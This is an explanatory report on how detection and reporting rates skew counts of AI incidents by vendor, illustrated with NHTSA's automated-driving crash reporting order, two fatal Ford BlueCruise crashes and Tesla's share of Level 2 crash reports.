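# Detection and Reporting Bias Across Vendors in AI Incident Data

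## What does a count of AI incidents measure?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Examples include a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist, a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm, and a fraud-detection program accusing innocent families. Public databases hold thousands of such events from 2016 onwards. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) merged three of these databases and found 9,001 incidents up to September 2026. The records usually name the companies involved, so anyone can count the incidents for each company and read the totals as a safety ranking.

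That ranking can be backwards. A harm enters the data only if someone notices it, connects it with an AI system and reports it, and companies differ in how much of this they do. A company that watches its products closely and publishes what it finds can have a longer incident record than a company whose products do more harm. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI systems, when they built an index of incidents partly from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. They noted that companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

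### Incidents, reports and who files them

An incident's vendor is the company that develops, sells or operates the AI system behind it. An incident can have several vendors, as when one company trains a language model, another builds a customer-service bot on it, and an airline puts the bot on its website.

A report is a record of an incident, and one incident can have many reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews a catalogue that outside contributors submit reports to and human editors maintain. At the time of the review, it held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. Counting reports would therefore give about four times the number of incidents, and most of the excess would go to the vendors that newspapers cover most.

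An incident count also depends on how editors group harms into entries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could treat that as one incident or as one for each family, and the database has a single entry for it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the same database for cases from 2025 in which a conversational AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found twelve entries and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms, nearly all of them in two entries that summarised a widespread pattern.

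Some incident data come from mandatory reporting, in which a law or an official order tells certain companies what they must report and how soon. The US road-safety agency NHTSA has required named companies to report certain automated-driving crashes since 2021, under its Standing General Order. Reporting duties for AI more generally are narrow. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. The EU AI Act uses its own category, "serious incident", with deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

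In news-based collection, contributors, editors or software gather public documents such as press articles and court filings. The three databases that Allmendinger and colleagues merged all use some version of this method. Where a vendor has a duty to report, it is the main source, and the record can hardly contain more than the vendor knows. A news-based database can also include a harm that the vendor never heard of, because a victim spoke to a journalist or filed a lawsuit.

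How much a vendor knows about incidents depends heavily on telemetry, the data a product automatically sends back to its maker. For example, a car may send a message when its airbags deploy. A chatbot company that runs its model on its own servers can check conversations with classifiers, programs that flag harmful text. A vendor without such data must wait for complaints.

### From harm to record

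Mengesha and colleagues describe how incidents reach a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and scope. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take ten times the right dose of a medicine, and he spends two nights in hospital.

He and his doctors notice that something went wrong, but the vendor does not unless its software flags the conversation or the man complains. Vendors differ a good deal in how they detect harm, at least on paper. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) read the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Seven explicitly described monitoring of users, six described monitoring of outputs, and six offered a channel for reporting problems. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA each had explicit entries under six of the eight headings in the paper's table,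 and Meta had none. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that the frameworks are an imperfect guide to practice. For instance, they found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, yet Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it bans, which Trout and colleagues used in their index.

The type of product can also affect what share of harms a company detects. An overdose is a sudden, physical event that can be reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, names dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional dysregulation as harms that rarely produce a single reportable event. A company that sells companion chatbots may therefore detect a smaller share of the harms its products cause than a carmaker does, even if it tries just as hard.

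The overdose must next be attributed to the chatbot and to a company. The hospital records an accidental overdose, and perhaps nobody asks where the man got the dose. Even if someone does, it may be impossible to establish that he would have taken the right dose without the chatbot. Paeth and colleagues regard this sort of uncertainty about causes as partly unavoidable. If the man used a pharmacy's app that ran on another firm's model, the model's developer may also never learn of the case. Of the eleven developers that Sidhu and colleagues examined, only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways to trace outputs or failures in products that others build on their technology.

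A record of the conversation then has to exist and survive. Logs may cover too little of what the system did, and people can lose, corrupt or destroy them. Some vendors deliberately keep less because logs of what users type are a privacy risk. That may be a good reason, but it still makes the vendor's incident record shorter.

A vendor's interests have the most influence at the disclosure stage. Someone with a complaint can go to a newspaper or a lawyer. The vendor can tell a regulator, publish an account, or settle the complaint and say nothing. Trout and colleagues point out that concern for reputation discourages companies from disclosing AI failures in business settings, where the true number of failures is unknown.

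The last two filters depend mostly on the database. Someone has to pick up the story, which is more likely if it is dramatic, in English and about a famous company. The incident must also fit the database's definition. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm", while the EU's legal category covers harm to a person's health only if it is serious or fatal. If the man had noticed the mistake before he swallowed anything, his case could have qualified for the database but would have fallen outside the EU category. A near miss like that leaves no patient and no lawsuit, so it would often come to light only through the vendor's own monitoring. A count based on a wider definition therefore depends more on how well each vendor monitors for incidents.

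Vendors differ most at detection, recording and disclosure, where their own choices decide the outcome. They differ less at attribution, where much depends on how visible the AI is in the product. They have little control over capture and scope, although fame affects capture, and how a company interprets the word "serious" can affect scope.

Small differences in how many harms pass each filter grow because the losses multiply. If 80% of a vendor's harms get through each of the six filters, 26% reach the database. If 60% get through each filter, fewer than 5% do.

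### Four factors in one number

A short formula holds most of this:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × detection rate × reporting rate**

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of true incidents per unit of exposure. The detection rate is the share of true incidents that the vendor learns of. It covers the funnel's first two filters, because a vendor that knows of an injury but doesn't know its system was involved has not detected an incident. The reporting rate is the share of detected incidents that reach the database. The capture rate is the share of true incidents that reach the database, which equals the detection rate multiplied by the reporting rate.

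Mengesha and colleagues say that raw counts combine exposure, the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, and how likely people are to observe and report incidents. The formula separates observing from reporting because a company can detect harm without disclosing it.

For simplicity, it assumes one record per true incident, so duplicates and false alarms would need their own terms. It also assumes that incidents enter the data through the vendor. In a news-based database, outsiders can report harms the vendor missed, so the capture rate has the same meaning but is no longer just the product of the vendor's own two rates.

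A count gives only the left-hand side of the equation. A vendor with 40 recorded incidents in 10 million sessions has a recorded rate of 4 per million. Its true harm rate could be 4 per million if every harm reaches the database, 40 if 10% do, or 400 if 1% do. All three rates fit the record exactly, and more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Outsiders often do not know the exposure, and even if they did, the equation would still have three unknowns.

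An invented pair of vendors shows how far the ranking can go wrong.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 million sessions | 10 million sessions |
| Harm rate | 20 per million | 40 per million |
| True incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Detected incidents | 160 | 80 |
| Reporting rate | 90% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 144 | 40 |
| Capture rate | 72% | 10% |

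Vendor A has 3.6 times as many recorded incidents as Vendor B, even though its harm rate is half as high, because its capture rate is 7.2 times as high (0.5 × 7.2 = 3.6). When two vendors have equal exposure, the safer one will have more recorded incidents if its capture rate is higher by a larger factor than its harm rate is lower. Vendor A's harm rate is half of Vendor B's, so it will have more recorded incidents whenever its capture rate is more than double Vendor B's.

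Exposure can distort a count in the same way. In their study of self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of US conversations in which a conversational AI system gave a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harm per conversation fell by nearly half. These figures are rough, since they extend OpenAI's data about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a weight of 59% to the finding that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell, and 10% to the finding that harm per conversation had risen. The rest was undecided.

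One reason to prefer studying trends is that a constant bias cancels out. If a database captures 5% of some harm in both years, the ratio between the two years is right even though both counts are far too low. In a comparison between vendors, the bias cancels only if their capture rates are equal, and nothing in the way the data arise makes them equal. A single vendor's trend can also be wrong if the vendor installs better monitoring between one year and the next.

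Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* distinguishes under-ascertainment, when sick people never see a doctor, from underreporting, when they do but the health system fails to notify the case properly. These correspond fairly closely to the detection rate and the reporting rate. The boundary is partly a matter of convention. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* counts a wrong diagnosis as under-reporting, whereas the AI equivalent, a harm that nobody traces to the system, lowers the detection rate in the formula above. The product of the two rates is the same either way, and the Dutch study made its correction in one step for some diseases and in two for others.

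The correction is a multiplier, equal to one divided by the capture rate. *Estimation of the Expected Change in Domestic Human Salmonella Cases in Sweden* uses multipliers of 6.7 for Sweden, 16.6 for the Netherlands and 10 for Denmark in one of its calculations. A hundred reported cases would then mean 670 infections in Sweden and 1,660 in the Netherlands. These multipliers are uncertain, because they rest on expert opinion and a reconstruction of the reporting chain, and the Danish range ran from 5 to 20. Still, nobody in the field would rank the three countries on reported cases alone. No comparable set of multipliers exists for AI vendors, and estimating one is hard.

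### Why harms go missing

Vendor B failed to detect 320 of its 400 incidents, and it detected another 40 but did not report them. Outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart because they have no record of either. The incidents are missing for different reasons, so a remedy for one group may not help with the other.

Incident counts omit some harms because the vendor does not look for them. It may collect no telemetry, or monitor only some of its products. The remedy is a duty to monitor. The EU AI Act imposes this duty on providers of high-risk systems, though Mengesha and colleagues observe that neither the Act nor its accompanying code of practice specifies a method for analysing the data.

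Vendors that look for harms still miss some. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Production incidents are operational faults, so the share may be very different for harm to users, but it suggests how much a well-equipped operator can miss. To find these harms, a vendor needs better detection tools and an easy way for users to complain. A stricter duty to report would achieve little, because a vendor cannot report harms it does not know about.

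A low detection rate could come from any of these problems. Leaving complaints aside, Vendor B's 20% could come from a good monitor that runs on only a quarter of its traffic and finds 80% of the harms there, or from a poor monitor that runs on all of it and finds 20%. Vendor B should extend its monitoring in the first case and replace the monitor in the second.

A count also misses harms that a vendor finds but does not disclose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data about incidents in their own systems, but that outsiders can neither analyse those incidents nor hold the developer to account while the data stay inside the company. Public sources don't show how common this is. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 known incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported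 33 of them, or 1.7%. This low share is weak evidence of concealment, because securities law requires companies to disclose what would matter to an investor, and a single incident rarely does at a company the size of Alphabet. The appropriate remedy is a duty to report harms whether or not they matter to investors, backed by inspections.

If a regulator imposed that duty on both invented vendors and each obeyed it fully, Vendor A would go from 144 records to 160 and Vendor B from 40 to 80, so the safer company would still have twice as many records. If Vendor B instead raised its detection rate to Vendor A's 80% and kept reporting half of what it found, its record would quadruple to 160 without any change in its product. The counts would show the true two-to-one ratio, with 288 records for Vendor B and 144 for Vendor A, only if Vendor B matched Vendor A on both rates.

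## How does a crash get into the US automated-driving data?

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 to help find safety defects in a fast-changing technology. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the agency served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers. NHTSA has amended it three times since, most recently in 2025.

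The order covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises throughout, and automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task while engaged, as in a driverless taxi.

### Which crashes count

Only companies that NHTSA has named and formally served have to report. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order. They include carmakers such as Ford, suppliers such as Bosch and Mobileye, and driverless-vehicle developers such as Nuro. Drivers and dealers do not have to report.

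NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current tests for whether an incident must be reported. It must involve a crash on a public road, meaning a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's own vehicle does not have to hit anything. If it brakes sharply and someone alleges that this made another car swerve into a wall, that also counts as a crash.

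The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. A crash still meets this condition if the driver switched the system off 20 seconds before impact, or tried to switch it on during the window and failed. NHTSA keeps the window at 30 seconds because handing over control takes time and drivers can be confused about whether the system is on. A report therefore shows that the system was in use, or nearly so, shortly before a crash, but not that it caused the crash.

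The last test is severity, and the threshold depends on the technology. A company must report a Level 2 crash if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user. That term covers anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The injured person or the airbag can be in any of the vehicles involved. A company must also report an ADS crash if a vehicle is towed away. It has five calendar days to report any of these crashes.

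Companies must also report less serious ADS crashes by the 15th of the following month. These are crashes with expected property damage of more than $1,000, and crashes with less damage in which the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company must therefore report a driverless taxi that scrapes a bollard, but not a car that does the same while using driver assistance.

NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year and 3,704 Level 2 reports, although Level 2 systems are far more common. About 2,615 of the ADS reports would be monthly reports, which have no Level 2 equivalent. Comparing a robotaxi company's total with a carmaker's is therefore misleading, even if both detect every crash.

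A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### The duty starts with "notice"

The deadlines run from the day the company receives "notice" of a crash, which may be long after the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly as any information from any source, such as a signal from the vehicle, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. An allegation is enough, even if the company has not confirmed it. Some commenters raised concerns about the definition in 2026, but NHTSA kept it. The agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh.

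This gives companies little room to withhold crashes they know about, but the order does not require them to find out about crashes. A carmaker does not have to equip its cars to send a signal after a crash, or even to record whether driver assistance was on. In the formula for recorded incidents, the order pushes the reporting rate towards 100% but leaves the detection rate to the company, so a company that learns of every crash and one that learns of a tenth of them can both comply in full.

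For a Level 2 crash, the company needs to know that the crash was serious enough and that the driver-assistance system was engaged. Telemetry may show that an airbag deployed but not whether the system was on. A customer may describe the crash without mentioning the system.

### NHTSA's warnings about its own data

NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that data recording and telemetry can vary widely between manufacturers. Level 2 cars generally belong to private owners, so a manufacturer without good telemetry may learn of a crash late, or never if the owner doesn't get in touch.

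The agency that collects the reports says that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one with limited access to data simply because it knows of more. This is the same problem as in the invented example of Vendors A and B. The agency also tells readers not to assume that the data are statistically representative of all crashes.

NHTSA is less worried about ADS. These vehicles carry many sensors and tend to have good telemetry, so their companies can generally report crashes quickly and in detail. Many also belong to fleets that the developer or operator owns. Detection rates are therefore probably high among robotaxi companies and much more varied among carmakers.

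Companies also do not have to report how many vehicles they have made or operate, or how far those vehicles have travelled, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reports in 2026. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison scorecards, and said it could obtain mileage when it investigates a company.

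An investigator looking for defects can act on one alarming crash without knowing the crash rate. But uneven detection still affects early warning, because a maker that hears of few crashes gives NHTSA few leads. The agency says it also reviews police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to check that companies are reporting what they should.

A company's first report of a crash may be incomplete. The company must update it if important new information arrives, but does not have to look for such information. NHTSA gives multiple reports of the same crash a shared incident number where it can match them, but a missing or wrong vehicle identification number can prevent a match.

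### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

Two crashes in early 2024 show how little a carmaker may learn from its own cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode.

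The first car hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, on the evening of 24 February, killing the Honda's driver. The second car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia early on 3 March when it hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. According to the police, the Toyota had broken down and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help.

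Ford was collecting data from both cars. One of its programmes, which the NTSB calls Telematic One, records speed, acceleration, location and the status of BlueCruise once a second on highways that Ford has mapped for hands-free driving. It sends the data to Ford periodically over mobile or Wi-Fi networks. In San Antonio it captured about ten minutes of the trip, ending five and a half minutes before the crash. In Philadelphia it captured none of the trip, and its last data came from the night before.

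Another programme, Telematic Two, runs on a random selection of cars. It sends a few variables whenever the driver-monitoring system changes state, such as when the system warns the driver to look at the road. Its last record came 6 seconds before the San Antonio crash and 23 seconds before the Philadelphia crash.

Neither programme sent a crash signal, because Ford designed them to evaluate BlueCruise, not to find reportable crashes. The data they transmit do not include whether an airbag deployed. Drivers can also opt out of sharing data after they first activate BlueCruise and keep using it, so even a programme designed to find crashes would miss some cars.

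Ford has a system called 911 Assist that responds to a crash by calling the emergency services through the driver's phone. It is off by default, and the San Antonio police received no call from it. In Philadelphia it started a call about two seconds after the impact and completed it some seven minutes later, after several attempts. The Pennsylvania police knew of no such call, and Ford suggested the call may have gone to a centre in neighbouring New Jersey. Ford collects data on these calls through another programme, but the data included only the status of equipment such as the airbags and seat belts, and nothing about BlueCruise.

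Ford's programmes had recorded both facts that made the Philadelphia crash reportable. The 911 Assist data showed that the airbags had deployed, and Telematic Two showed BlueCruise in hands-free mode 23 seconds before impact, inside the 30-second window. Nobody at Ford appears to have connected the two records. The order's definition of notice includes "vehicle reports" but doesn't specify whether unread data qualifies.

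Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on 8 March, 13 days after it happened, when the driver posted about it on an online forum that Ford staff monitor. The company obtained the police report the next day and reported the crash to NHTSA. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash on 4 April, 32 days after it happened. The NTSB contacted Ford because a state police officer had asked an NTSB investigator whether the agency had experience with BlueCruise.

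At the time, the order gave companies one day after learning of a death to report it. If the forum post and the NTSB's call were Ford's first notice, the earlier delays of two and four weeks did not break the deadline.

The cars held more information, but investigators had to remove the recording modules and needed Ford's help to read the BlueCruise data. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module had not recorded the crash. The NTSB says that without Ford's support, neither it nor the local police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

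Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16, and the source of another 11 is unknown. Two reports list telematics as the source, but one of these concerned a test of a system still in development, and according to the description in the other, the driver told Ford. None of the 35 can therefore be clearly traced to a signal from a customer's car. Tesla, which filed about 85% of all Level 2 reports, learned of most of its crashes through telematics.

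The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes, and it recommended changes. The Ford case is good evidence of how crashes go missing, but we can't estimate how many Ford missed from two that it eventually found. Fatal crashes should be the easiest for a manufacturer to learn about, since they attract police, journalists and lawyers. Ford may well detect a smaller share of crashes in which an airbag deployed and nobody was badly hurt.

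### What changed in June 2025

Reuters reported in late 2024 that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams had recommended eliminating the crash reporting programme, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). NHTSA kept the programme but narrowed it in the third amendment to its order. The table compares that amendment with the version it replaced, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023).

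| | From 15 May 2023 | From 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crash with a death, hospital treatment or an airbag deployment | Report | Report |
| Level 2 crash with a tow-away only | Report | No report |
| Level 2 crash with a vulnerable road user | Report if the person was involved, even without being hit | Report if a vehicle hit the person |
| Minor ADS crash | Report every crash | Report if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle |
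| Several companies responsible for the vehicle or its equipment | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| Deadline after notice of a death | One day, with an update on the tenth | Five days |
| Month without new crashes or updates | Report that there is nothing new | No report |

A Level 2 crash that leaves a car undrivable now goes unreported if no airbag deploys, nobody goes to hospital and no vehicle hits a vulnerable road user. The order limits the tow-away trigger to ADS, although the NTSB's report still lists it for Level 2 after the change. The rule on vulnerable road users also became narrower. If a car brakes to avoid a swerving cyclist and another car runs into it, the crash used to be reportable even if nobody was hurt, but now it must meet another trigger.

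The ADS crashes that drop out of the data are mainly minor bumps in which another driver hits a stationary driverless vehicle. NHTSA designed the new limits to filter out many of these.

Crash counts that span 16 June 2025 therefore mix two definitions. Suppose a robotaxi company has 100 crashes in the year before the change and 100 in the year after, and 30 each year are low-cost collisions in which another driver hits one of its stationary cars. Its reported crashes fall from 100 to 70 even though it had the same number of crashes. A competitor whose cars spend less time stopped in traffic might see a smaller fall, so the new rules can also change how companies compare.

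The rule that one company's report is usually enough should reduce double counting, but it can also leave a vendor out of the record. If a carmaker reports a crash in a car that runs another company's software, the software company no longer has to file its own report unless it has materially different information.

At the same time, NHTSA changed how it classifies crashes in its charts. It used to classify a crash as ADS if the vehicle was equipped with such a system, but it now uses the type of system that the company says was engaged. Some companies had confused the two categories in earlier reports, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the errors.

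An analyst can partly correct for the rule change by applying the narrower rules to both periods. For Level 2 systems, this mostly means removing older reports triggered only by a tow-away. It is harder for ADS because someone has to judge whether the damage in an old crash exceeded $1,000, which companies had no reason to do under the earlier order.

The law firm Sidley observed in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment significantly eased some obligations but left the order's basic structure intact. NHTSA's estimate of the time companies spend on reporting fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Consumer Reports complained that the new version no longer covered some crashes and did not meaningfully address underreporting. The complaint is justified on detection, because the duty to report still begins with notice, and a carmaker with poor telemetry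 still doesn't have to report crashes it never learns about.

### What companies may withhold

NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies can claim that three fields contain confidential business information. These are the automated system's version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions the maker designed the system for), and the narrative, a free-text account of the crash.

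To claim that information is confidential, a company ticks a box beside the field and sends NHTSA a supporting request. In the narrative, it must also bracket the passages it wants withheld. NHTSA withholds the material until its chief counsel decides on the claim, and says it cannot share confidential material even with state governments. NHTSA separately removes personal information, including the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and the day of the crash.

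Redaction limits what outsiders can learn from a company's crash reports, though it does not change the number of crashes on record. If a company redacts the system's version, outsiders cannot check whether crashes became rarer after a software update. They may also be unable to tell who made the mistake if the narrative is redacted, although fields such as the vehicle's movement before the crash and its damage remain public. Two companies with the same number of crashes can therefore provide very different amounts of evidence about what went wrong.

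Each company decides whether to claim confidentiality, so the practice can differ between companies. NHTSA marks the resulting redactions in its public files, so anyone can count how often each company uses them. Tesla's records have attracted particular attention. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three further fatal crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was reportedly engaged, and raised questions about what the public can learn from redacted federal records.

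### The order's status in 2026

The third amendment applies from 24 April 2025 and is due to run until April 2028. Federal agencies also need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect this kind of information, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid approval number. The office had last approved the order's reporting requirements in March 2023, for three years.

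On 4 March 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on renewing the order. It received 14 comments, most of them supportive. In late May it announced that it would ask for another three years and keep the order in its current form. It rejected proposals to drop Level 2 systems, to add near misses and to require independent verification of reports.

The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment on its scope. As of the May notice, it had not proposed a text. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also developing new safety requirements. These cover how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, not what their makers must report after a crash.

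## Does better telemetry explain Tesla's share of reported crashes?

Tesla files far more Level 2 crash reports than any other company, and its defenders attribute this to telemetry. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while most rivals wait for customers to report crashes, so Tesla learns of crashes that another carmaker would never hear about. NHTSA considered this explanation when it investigated Autopilot, Tesla's basic Level 2 system, and concluded in 2024 that telemetry did not fully account for the difference.

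### Tesla's share since 2022

NHTSA published its first crash data in June 2022. Its *Summary Report* (2022) counted 392 Level 2 crashes reported by 12 companies up to 15 May. Tesla had 273 of them, Honda 90 and Subaru 10, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Says 273 Teslas With Automated Driving Systems Have Crashed*, and no other carmaker had more than five. Tesla's share was therefore 70%.

Tesla's share has grown since then. By January 2025 Tesla had reported over 1,600 crashes, more than four in five of the total, according to NPR's *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes* (2025). Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) merged NHTSA's current file with its archive, kept the latest version of each report and found 3,763 Tesla crashes, about 85% of the total. That leaves roughly 660 for all the other companies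 combined. The NTSB also found a share of about 85% when it investigated the two Ford crashes, so the figure does not depend on how Electrek removed duplicates. In October 2026, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* still put the share at roughly 85%, with nearly 4,000 crashes.

Tesla's reported crashes are also rising quickly. Electrek counted 269 in the first half of 2024, 476 in the first half of 2025 and 826 in the first half of 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported a monthly record of 236 for July. The true increase from 2025 to 2026 is probably larger, because Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow-away stopped being reportable in June 2025. Counts for recent months also tend to grow as late reports arrive. One update to NHTSA's files raised the May 2026 total by 139, to 207.

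### The case for telemetry

When an airbag deploys in a Tesla, the car normally sends data to the company over the mobile network. Most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customer claims, which they followed up by gathering information or inspecting the car.

NHTSA acknowledged from the start that this difference could skew its data. Telemetry was the most common source of the first Level 2 reports, followed by complaints and claims. In its press release, NHTSA said the data "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another".

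Tesla executives think the reporting rule is unfair for this reason, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Reuters that Tesla likely reports a "far greater proportion of their incidents" than other carmakers. Smith has no stake in Tesla's reputation that would explain the remark. The Ford crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia also show how easily a carmaker with weaker crash telemetry can miss even a fatal crash.

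### Cars and miles

Adjusting for exposure, the main rival explanation, widens the gap between Tesla and Honda. Tesla had about 830,000 cars with driver-assistance systems on the road in 2022, and Honda said it had about six million (Michigan Public, 2022). Tesla had three times as many reported crashes as Honda in total, but 22 times as many per equipped car (329 per million cars, compared with 15).

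If telemetry alone explained the gap between Tesla and Honda, Tesla's capture rate would have to be 22 times Honda's, and Honda would have missed at least 95% of its reportable crashes. But Tesla drivers may also use driver assistance much more, which would lead to more crashes with the system engaged. The table shows how much the calculation changes with different amounts of use. The figures in the first column are invented because nobody has published the real one.

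| Miles with the system on, per Tesla compared with per Honda | Honda's capture rate if Tesla's is 100% and both systems are equally safe |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5% |
| 5 times as many | 23% |
| 10 times as many | 46% |
| 22 times as many | 100% |

A fivefold difference in use and a 23% capture rate at Honda are both believable, and together they would remove the gap, as would many other combinations. But the same crash counts are also compatible with Tesla's system being several times as dangerous as Honda's.

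Smith thought that heavier use and a larger number of equipped cars partly explained Tesla's share of reported crashes. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Honda's six million equipped cars. He added that Teslas may more often get into "situations that they aren't capable of handling". If so, heavy use would raise the crash rate per mile as well as the number of miles.

Rohan Patel, a former Tesla vice president, told NPR that "the rate of those incidents is quite low". Outsiders cannot check this from the crash reports, which contain no mileage. Electrek believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than any other company's customers, but says Tesla publishes no mileage data that anyone can independently audit.

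Fatal crashes offer a rough test of the telemetry explanation. Other carmakers should learn of fatal crashes more easily than of less serious ones, so if better telemetry explains Tesla's share of reported crashes, its share of fatal ones should be lower. Reuters found that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported up to 15 October 2024, or 89%. That is at least as high as its share of all reported Level 2 crashes, which counts against the telemetry explanation.

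This is weak evidence, though, because there were only forty-five crashes and a manufacturer can learn of a death without learning that driver assistance was on. Electrek has matched several of Tesla's fatal reports to local news stories that never mentioned driver assistance. If the cars had come from a company without useful telemetry, that company could have read the stories and still had no reason to report the crashes.

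### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who used to advise NHTSA, told NPR that in the agency's data she "saw crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas". Uneven detection across manufacturers could also create that impression. To find out whether Autopilot had a defect, NHTSA needed to look at how the crashes happened.

It did so in investigation EA22002, which it opened in June 2022 as an upgrade of an earlier inquiry and closed on 25 April 2024. The investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. For the 446 that occurred between early 2018 and August 2022, they studied the cars' camera video, data logs and event data recorders. The other 510 came from reports under the Standing General Order over the following year. For these, the investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs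 for some.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks the total down as follows.

| Finding | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver seems to have switched off automatic steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
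| Too little information to judge | 131 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 |
| A test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, was involved | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), bases its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows and sets aside the other 489. Investigators therefore learned little or nothing about the suspected defect from more than half of the crashes in which someone had alleged Autopilot use. This is another reason not to treat a carmaker's crash total as a count of harms its system caused.

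The 211 frontal crashes were the most serious group, with 13 fatal crashes and 14 deaths. NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes from the earlier period to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with ten seconds or more. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

Five seconds is usually enough time to brake. But investigators examined what drivers did in 135 incidents and found that 82% either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% either did not steer or steered only in the last second. In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time.

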